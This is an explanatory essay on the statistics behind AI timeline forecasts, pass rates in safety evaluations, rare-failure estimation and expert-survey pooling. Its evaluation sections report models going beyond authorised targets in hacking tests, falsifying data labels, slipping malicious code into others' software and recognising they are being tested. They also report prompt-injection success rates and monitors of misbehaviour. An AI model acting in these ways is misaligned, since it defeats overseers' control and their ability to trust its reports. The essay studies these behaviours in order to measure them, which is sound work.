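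In April, the forecasters brought their medians forward by about a year and a half. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives new doubling times of 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, down from 5.5 for both. If growth is a plain exponential, going from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes to three years takes 12.3 doublings, or roughly 68 months at the old pace and 49 at Kokotajlo's new one. Lowering the required horizon to one year removes about six more months. Most of the change therefore came from new data, although the forecasters had to decide how far to trust the recent trend.

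Opus 4.6 influenced the forecast in two ways. Its METR result supported the shorter doubling time, and Kokotajlo was so impressed with the model that he lowered the requirement. These could be separate pieces of evidence, since using a model reveals things that a benchmark doesn't. But if he was impressed by the same abilities that METR measured, he counted them twice.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed the structure of the forecast in their August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, because they saw two problems with using horizons. Nobody knew which horizon, if any, corresponded to an automated coder, and people disagreed strongly about whether growth was superexponential. The forecasters gave the most weight to a new measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. They extrapolated uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1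 means AI gives no help.

Their simple version has three inputs. Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one input at a time gives the other dates below.

| Inputs | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
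| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | April 2030 |

The required level now matters much less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the value in the full model, adds less than four months, whereas raising a required horizon from 1 year to 125 years adds 28 months at a doubling time of four months. The current level is now much harder to estimate. METR's tests provide a horizon for each model, but estimates of coding uplift range from 1.04, which Kokotajlo took from a METR study as roughly a lower bound, to 4, which Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. Switching between these two estimates moves the date by more than two and a half years.

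The doubling time has a similar weakness. It drew on two Anthropic surveys, which put uplift at 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 the following spring. According to a footnote by the AI Futures Project, the first figure was the median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second was a geometric mean. Part of the apparent growth may come from comparing different statistics for different groups. The forecasters didn't rely on the raw survey figures alone, and their 5-month doubling time is much longer than the 2 months those figures imply.

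The methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, with one exception for Lifland, and admitted that they might still have been biased towards their existing views.

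A median can convey little of a forecaster's full distribution. Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% quantiles for the arrival of an automated coder were January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's were June 2027 and October 2070. Their forecasts were five months apart at the 10% quantile but about 40 years apart at the 90% quantile.

### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

The next revision followed new evidence from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its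 AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

The public part of the evidence is a capability index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval assumes METR's way of analysing the benchmarks. Other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave an estimate of 1.4. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

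The choice of trend line also matters. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph with a sudden jump when Anthropic built its first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, and this fits the data quite well. Only the slope would continue, so a forecaster who accepts this version should expect future progress at less than twice the old pace. METR rejected the idea that there was only a jump, and evidence from unreleased models supports that conclusion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

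METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. The evaluators add that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% figure depends on the redacted evidence, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

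The exact factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Readers of the public statement could not have known how close the estimate was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra reads the November evidence as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration, but an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 does not establish whether the true value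 is above or below 2.

Cotra also calculated how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double in speed. Capabilities depend on algorithms as well as training compute, and AI mainly speeds up improvement in algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, which is 6 to 9. Cotra widened this range to 4 to 9 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it, then raised the estimate to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find.

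Squaring also magnifies the uncertainty in METR's figure, so an estimate of "ten times" is much less certain than one of "twice". With the same assumptions, and before Cotra's later adjustments, a 1.3-fold overall acceleration requires labour to be only 2 to 3 times as fast, while a 3-fold acceleration requires it to be 16 to 25 times as fast.

### From twice as fast to a date in 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now used a more demanding milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of them expected it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

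They took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. This agrees with splitting the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Splitting the extra speed instead gives 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1), or 1.8. The two methods differ little at the central estimate of 2, but at METR's upper value of 3 they give 2.4 and 2.6.

The range matters far more than how it is split. Raising 1.3 and 3 to the power 0.8 gives about 1.2 and 2.4, but this still treats METR's 80% guess as exact. If AI caused only half of a twofold acceleration, its factor would be 1.4.

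Lifland and colleagues turned the new evidence into dates in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on whether they included uncertainty in the parameters. Other simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of their existing simulation in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027.

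The forecast did not include dates for the ends of METR's range, but rough ones are easy to work out. September 2027 is ten months after the forecast, which at twice the historical pace amounts to about 20 months of ordinary progress. That much progress would take about 15 months at 1.3 times the historical pace and a little under 7 months at 3 times. The share of the acceleration that comes from AI does not affect this calculation.

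| Overall acceleration | Factor due to AI | Date if the pace stays constant | Date from the filtered simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | February 2028 | probably close to the August forecast |
| 2 | 1.7 | September 2027 | February 2027 |
| 3 | 2.4 | June 2027 | probably before February 2027 |

The last column has a wider range because the simulation also uses the acceleration to infer how much research AI can already do. A speed-up at the low end would have been roughly what the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected this year (1.15 to 1.3, according to Mowshowitz), and Kokotajlo would still have given the milestone even odds of arriving by around the end of 2028. At the high end, the simulation would put the milestone weeks away.

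February 2027 is the least reliable of these dates. An acceleration of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4% chance in the August model, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which favoured fast progress more than the others' did. The filtered runs therefore come from the tail of the model, where the results depend heavily on the shapes of distributions that nobody had much reason to check.

Filtering on 1.7 also treats an uncertain estimate as a measurement. Suppose the model's median had been 1.25, with a 4% chance of exceeding 1.7, and that 1.2 to 2.4 is an 80% interval for the new evidence. If both are lognormal, combining them gives a best estimate of about 1.4, which is closer to the model's median because the model's distribution is narrower than the evidence's. A forecaster who no longer trusts the model should go higher, but then has little reason to trust the dates its runs produce.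 Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model without reaching firm conclusions, and their overall forecast of 2027 doesn't depend on the February date.

When they also required the runs to match an AI-driven acceleration of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later, because most runs that reached 1.7 by November had been speeding up more steeply than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the estimate is strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would already have stopped AI labour from helping much, but such a shortage could still arise later, when AI researchers have more ideas than chips to test them on.

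## Pass rates and rare failures in AI evaluations

Most of the benchmarks behind these forecasts produce pass rates, as do safety evaluations, which measure how often a model refuses harmful requests or stays within its instructions. People use pass rates to predict how a model will behave on untested tasks. That requires assumptions, even though a pass rate looks more solid than a forecast because it is just one count divided by another.

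### What a pass rate assumes

Suppose a model passes 82 of 100 tasks. Anyone who reads 82% as its chance of success in real use assumes that the tasks are a random sample of real ones, that the results are independent, that every task deserves equal weight, and that differently worded instructions would have given the same result.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, spelled out the first assumption by treating a test's questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. If the results are also independent, the standard error of a pass rate p on n questions follows from the binomial distribution:

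standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 82 passes in 100 trials, the standard error of the pass rate is 3.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 74.5% to 89.5%.

Related questions break the independence assumption. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several answers wrong. Miller recommended a clustered standard error for such tests:

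clustered standard error = √(SE² + C/n²)

C is the sum, over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group, of the product of the two scores' differences from the average score. It is large when questions in a group tend to succeed or fail together. On DROP, a reading test, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 points to 1.34, so the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. Clustering nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, but raised it by only a tenth on another reading test.

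Asking the same questions again reduces the standard error less than adding new ones. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Even unlimited repeats would then reduce the standard error by only 42%, the same reduction as tripling the number of questions.

The weighting of tasks can change an overall pass rate by much more than its standard error. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding tasks and 6,768 reasoning tasks. The model passed 47% of the coding tasks and 84% of the reasoning tasks. Its overall pass rate is 78% if every task counts equally, with a binomial standard error of only half a percentage point, but about 66% if the two subjects count equally.

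### Small tests

The binomial interval relies on a normal approximation, which works well for thousands of questions. Many newer tests are much smaller because expert questions are expensive to write. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that when a model passes every question or none, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval has no width.

They simulated tests with known true pass rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller tests. The bootstrap also performed badly. The Wilson interval, a formula that never goes below 0% or above 100%, worked well at every size they tried. So did a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior on the pass rate. After s passes and f failures, its posterior is a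 beta distribution, Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). For a model that passes 20 questions out of 20, both methods put the lower end of the interval at 84%.

The simulation drew its true pass rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method uses as its prior, which gave that method an advantage. Bowyer and colleagues also tried mismatched priors, and the Bayesian method still generally did at least as well as the normal approximation.

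The 92.5% figure is an average over all pass rates, and the approximation is much worse for rare failures. If a model fails 1% of the time, 37% of 100-question tests will contain no failures. The interval for the failure rate then contains only zero and excludes the true rate, so a nominal 95% interval includes the true rate only about 63% of the time.

Small tests also make thresholds hard to apply. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a developer who treats a model as dangerous if it scores above 25% on a benchmark. With 100 tasks and a uniform prior, a model that passes 24 has a 44% chance of a true pass rate above the threshold, and a model that passes 26 has a 62% chance. The developer would declare the first model safe and the second dangerous on nearly the same evidence.

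When a test covers several subjects with few tasks in each, an evaluator can score each subject separately, which gives noisy estimates, or combine them all, which hides differences. HiBayES uses a compromise called partial pooling. It treats the subjects' pass rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution along with the rates. Suppose a model passes 2 of 10 tasks in one subject, and its results in the other subjects count as much as ten more tasks with a 60% pass rate. The estimate for that subject is then (2 + 6)/20, or 40%.

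A prior for how much subjects differ partly determines how strongly the model pulls their estimates together. In the Claude example, this prior had a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, whereas the coding and reasoning results were 1.8 apart. Thousands of results outweighed the prior, but with only ten tasks per subject, the prior would have made the two estimates nearly equal.

Luettgau and colleagues also suggest calling two models equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This is a bad rule for small tests. A model that passes 6 of 10 tasks has an interval of 31% to 83%, so it would count as equivalent to both a model measured precisely at 40% and one measured precisely at 75%. Partial pooling, which evaluators still rarely use, is better supported. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that estimates of the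 effect of extra reasoning from partial pooling were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a clustered bootstrap.

### One attempt or several

Evaluators often give a model several attempts at each task. They may count a success if any of the k attempts works, or only if all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p:

- success in any of k attempts: 1 − (1 − p)^k
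- success in all k attempts: p^k

The first measure suits problems where someone can check the answers and keep a good one, while the second suits tasks that must succeed every time. The table shows three models that each succeed on 60% of single attempts.

| How success varies between tasks | Any of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 60% chance | 99% | 8% |
| Chances spread evenly from 20% to 100% | 95% | 21% |
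| 60% of tasks always succeed, the rest never do | 60% | 60% |

The choice of k, the number of attempts per task, can make the same model look near-perfect or nearly useless, or it can make no difference. METR's results are closer to the case where k makes no difference than they would be if attempts were independent, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome.

In safety tests, any-of-k measures the chance that a persistent attacker succeeds at least once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of its models, includes a test by the security company Gray Swan, which hid malicious instructions in material that the model had to read. Attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 8.5% figure alone could mean a success rate per attempt as low as 0.6%, if every scenario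 is equally vulnerable, or as high as 8.5%, if attacks always succeed in a few scenarios and never in the rest.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends replacing any-of-k scores with the average success rate and a Bayesian interval. On several maths competitions, this method ranked models more stably with fewer samples. The average success rate is a sensible default for comparing models, but assessing the risk from persistent attackers still requires the any-of-k score.

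### Zero failures in 100 tests

If a model passes 100 independent tests without failing, its observed failure rate is zero, but the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 3%. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − r)^100, which drops to 5% when r is 2.95%. For n tests without a failure, the upper bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

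Deciding whether to deploy a system usually requires a different number, such as the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 uses. Calculating that chance requires a prior distribution for the failure rate. With a uniform prior, the posterior after 100 trials with no failures is Beta(1, 101), whose mean is 1/102. The chance of no failures in the next m uses is then 101/(101 + m). For 1,000 uses this is about 9%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 91%. The Jeffreys prior for a pass rate, Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does and gives a posterior mean of 1/202.

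| Assumption | Mean failure rate | 95% upper bound | Chance of a failure in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate is the true rate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform prior | 0.98% | 2.9% | 91% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.50% | 1.9% | 70% |
| Log-uniform prior, from 1 in 100 million to 1 | 0.07% | 0.4% | 18% |

The log-uniform prior gives each power of ten the same probability. It is arguably the most realistic of the three for a behaviour that developers have trained a model to avoid, since a uniform prior gives even odds that the model fails more than half the time. But the log-uniform result depends on the prior's lower limit. Raising that limit to one in a million increases the last figure from 18% to 28%.

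Replacing the posterior with its mean would be another mistake. With a fixed failure rate of 0.98%, the probability of at least one failure in 1,000 uses is more than 99.99%. Under the full posterior it is 91%, because the distribution includes many much lower rates.

The prior matters so much here only because the model failed none of the 100 tests. If it had failed 10, the mean failure rate would be 10.8% with the uniform prior, 10.4% with the Jeffreys prior and 9.9% with the log-uniform one.

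### The failure rates in GPT-6 Astra's system card

Zero is a common headline number for safety. In one test, OpenAI gave models very difficult or impossible hacking exercises and planted a tempting target outside the permitted area. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra did so "in 0% of cases". (The system card gives 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort.) A result of 0% could come from 100 tests or 10,000, but the upper bound on the true rate would be 3% in the first case and 0.03% in the second. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that a zero rate in this test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

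The card gives 95% intervals for a fixed set of attempts to trick the model into helping with harm, but its table of misaligned behaviour in simulated workplaces has only bare percentages, including several of 0.0%. For example, Astra disrupted services in 0.3% of tests with a policy telling it when to ask for confirmation, and in 0.0% of tests without the policy. This difference isn't enough to conclude that the policy causes disruptions, and the table doesn't help readers judge how large a difference could arise by chance.

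Another result in the card shows how easily a small test can miss a rare failure. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a research task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both models. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, which OpenAI summarised as 53% fewer flags. Treating the two counts as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69% for the reduction. The improvement is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

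Another AI model decides what to flag, and its mistakes matter most when failures are rare. If this judge wrongly flags one safe response in 200, a model that never fails will appear to fail 0.5% of the time. Every flag in the monitor's most severe category had been a false positive, except for artificial cases that OpenAI used to check it. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the status quo in AI evaluation is to run statistics on uncorrected AI judgements or to report no uncertainty at all.

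### Extrapolating from small tests to deployment

Developers can't run three million tests for every dangerous behaviour, yet a popular model may answer billions of queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that a small test would not reveal. They measured the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, which they called the elicitation probability, instead of recording whether it did. A query that fails one time in a million looks safe in an ordinary test, but its elicitation probability still indicates how close the model is to failing.

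They converted each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Their main assumption is that, among the highest scores, the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises. The tail of a Gumbel distribution behaves this way, and the maximum of many random draws often follows that distribution. The logarithm of that share, plotted against the score, therefore forms a straight line in the tail. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it.

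Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Under the Gumbel assumption, it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the worst query in 100,000 would have a probability of about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues compared this with a lognormal assumption, under which −ln p is lognormal and the scores are normal. They fitted that distribution to all the queries, not just the top ten. The test queries asked for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. The table converts the average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

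| Forecast | Typical error, Gumbel tail | Typical error, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the single worst query | about 50-fold | about 240-fold |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | about 20-fold | about 330-fold |

The lognormal forecast was too low for the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail forecast. A normal distribution's tail falls faster than exponentially, so it makes extreme queries look rarer than they are. More test data made the lognormal forecasts of the share of risky queries worse, which suggests that the assumed distribution had the wrong shape.

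A 50-fold error is still large, even though most of these probabilities were tiny. In a more realistic test, which sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the typical error for the worst query was only about 1.5-fold. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether that query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The method fits a line through ten points, so its forecasts are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, so going from a thousand queries to a billion would extend the line a thousand times further than was checked. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when one fails.

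Newer methods estimate the failure rate of a fixed set-up more accurately. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) partly reverse the changes that safety training made to a model's word probabilities. This makes failures common enough to count, and they then extrapolate back to the unaltered model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With up to about 1,000 labelled answers, the method could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000 for versions of a small open model. Direct sampling can need hundreds of thousands of answers to estimate rates that low.

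*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged and periodically shifts effort towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in a failure. This makes sampling more efficient without assuming a shape for the tail of the distribution.

Comparing such methods involves another hidden choice, which is how to score their errors. On a logarithmic scale, an estimate of zero has infinite error whenever the true rate is positive, however small. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that stays finite at zero and lets evaluators penalise underestimates more than overestimates. They usually should in safety work, since an underestimate may lead someone to release a dangerous model.

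### Tests are not a random sample of use

All these intervals assume that the test resembles deployment, but evaluators often deliberately design tests that differ from it. OpenAI built many of its safety tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates on these tests are not representative of ordinary use. Miller's super-population is hypothetical, so nobody can check whether the questions are a fair sample of it. A 95% interval arguably leaves out the main uncertainty, which is how well the test represents deployment.

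A UK AI Security Institute test of Astra supports this objection. The institute gave the model difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Everything was simulated. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The 95% Wilson intervals are 9.5–15.2% and 0.1–1.4%, so neither interval could have been used to predict the rate under the other instructions.

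The failure rate in use would depend on the share of users who left the internet out of their instructions. It would be about 1.6% if a tenth of them did and about 11% if nine-tenths did. More runs would narrow both intervals but would not measure that share.

The model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of its samples at maximum reasoning effort, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI counts as better aligned may be a warning sign.

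The objection is weaker for comparisons. If two models face the same unrepresentative tests, an interval for the difference can still show whether one did better on them, though the size of the gap may not carry over to real use. Intervals also give a minimum for the uncertainty about real use, since a test that can't distinguish a 0% failure rate from 3% under controlled conditions can't do so for real use either.

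Replaying real tasks, as OpenAI did with its employees' coding work, deals with part of the problem because the tasks come from actual use. But OpenAI's employees are not typical users, and another AI model simulated the tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

The most important evidence sometimes comes from outside the planned tests. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after reports of how models behaved in incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

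## Combining the answers of many experts

Analysts often survey experts and combine their answers to estimate what no test can show, such as when AI will be able to replace every human worker or how likely it is to cause human extinction. They must choose how to word the question and how to pool the answers, and either choice can change the result more than the choice of distribution does.

The best-known source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts first ran in 2016. The October 2023 survey drew on 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reported a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 50% chance by 2116 that they could do the same for every occupation.

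### From three answers to a date

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone. Half of them, picked at random, saw the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and said how many years it would take for the chance of reaching the milestone to rise to each one. The other half saw three periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the chance of reaching the milestone within each.

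Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three pairs, choosing the two parameters that set its shape to minimise the squared differences between the curve's probabilities and the respondent's. Gamma distributions suit waiting times because they start at zero and have a long upper tail. The method works well for someone who answers 5, 20 and 50 years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, because a gamma curve that reaches 50% at 20 years can reach 10% at 4.9 years and 90% at about 53.

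They then averaged the respondents' fitted probabilities for each calendar year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tested these steps on the 2023 answers and found that the fits were often bad, with more than 15% extremely poor. A curve with two parameters can match two points exactly but usually not three, and squared error penalises a miss of 5 percentage points equally at 50% and at 99%. The fitted curve therefore tended to match two of a respondent's points and miss the third. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the curve gave 99.98%. This raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1, a factor of 777.

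Replacing the gamma distribution barely moved the pooled curve. Adamczewski tried other standard families of distributions, a measure of error that penalises misses near 0% and 100% more heavily, and flexible curves that pass through all three points. The flexible curves are his own proprietary product, which lends more credibility to his finding that they hardly matter.

He doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, though most of the fits were acceptable. Part of the explanation is that errors near 0% and 100% have little effect on an average of probabilities. The factor of 777 is an error of only 10 percentage points, which changes an average of 1,000 respondents by a hundredth of a point. The choice of family could still matter for estimating the probability of a very early arrival, outside the range of the respondents' answers.

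### Tasks or occupations, years or probabilities

Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the dates for the two milestones should be close. They were 69 years apart, and the gap exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and respondents also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away.

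Whether the question asked for years or probabilities also made a large difference to the answers. The table gives the median of the answers before any curve-fitting.

| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
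| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked to name a year put the 50% point for tasks at 20 years. Those asked to name a probability gave 30% for 20 years and did not reach 50% until 40 years. After fitting and averaging, the 50% dates were 17 and 34 years away. A survey using only one wording would have reported either 2040 or 2057, instead of the published 2047, which combines the two.

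The experts were randomly assigned one wording or the other, so the 17-year gap can't come from a difference between optimists and pessimists. Adamczewski notes that purists might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable" rather than divided.

Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the dates themselves because an error common to both surveys cancels out, just as a constant error in compute estimates doesn't affect the growth rate. Between 2022 and 2023, with nearly identical questions, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. Even the 2023 wording that produced the later date for tasks gave a shorter wait than the combined figure from 2022.

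Most readers hear only the date for tasks. Adamczewski looked at 20 publications that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that publishing both results separately doesn't stop people from treating one of them as the headline number.

Adamczewski's solution is to pool the answers to both questions with equal weight. This gives a 50% date of 2073.

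| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's recalculation puts the 50% date for occupations at 2110, six years earlier than the published date. The combined date depends on the choice to weight the two questions equally. More than twice as many people answered the question about tasks, so counting every respondent equally would make the combined date earlier.

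### Why the median gives a narrower forecast

In the table, the combined analysis reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than the analysis of either tasks or occupations alone. This happens because Adamczewski took the median of the respondents' probabilities in each year instead of the mean. Averaging the two groups' curves could not produce this result.

Suppose three experts are each certain of the year an event will happen, but one says 2030, one 2060 and one 2150. The mean probability that it has happened is one-third from 2030, two-thirds from 2060 and 100% from 2150. The median probability jumps from 0% to 100% in 2060, because from then on two of the three experts think the event has happened. Both methods give 2060 as the 50% date, but the mean gives an 80% range of 2030 to 2150, while the median puts all the probability on 2060. Taking the mean includes the experts' disagreement in the uncertainty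 about the date, while taking the median leaves most of it out.

The median is least stable when opinion is polarised. For full automation of occupations by 2080 or 2100, one large group of respondents gave probabilities near 0% and another gave probabilities near 100%. The median can then jump from one extreme to the other if a few people switch groups.

Adamczewski rates the impact of choosing between the mean and the median as high, and his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". He chose the median because, unlike the mean, it gives the same curve whether he pools probabilities for each year or years for each probability. When respondents were asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of automating all occupations, the median answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few respondents gave enormous numbers.

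He summarizes the median expert's view as a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, rather than as a single date. He also reports that the middle half of experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. The narrow band around the curve in earlier plots was a 95% confidence interval for the average respondent's view, which shrinks as more people answer, even if they disagree just as much. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot.

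### Three rules for pooling probabilities

For a single event, such as human extinction, each expert gives one probability and the analyst has to combine them. Besides the mean and the median, a common choice is the geometric mean of odds. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 10% is 1 to 9. The rule is:

- pooled odds: (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)
- pooled probability: pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

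This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back. The first two rows of the table are Adamczewski's examples.

| Answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 0.1%, 1% and 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 1.0% |

When the lower of two experts' answers falls from 1% to 0.1%, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by about two-thirds. This sensitivity is an advantage only if the expert who answered 0.1% has good reason to go that low.

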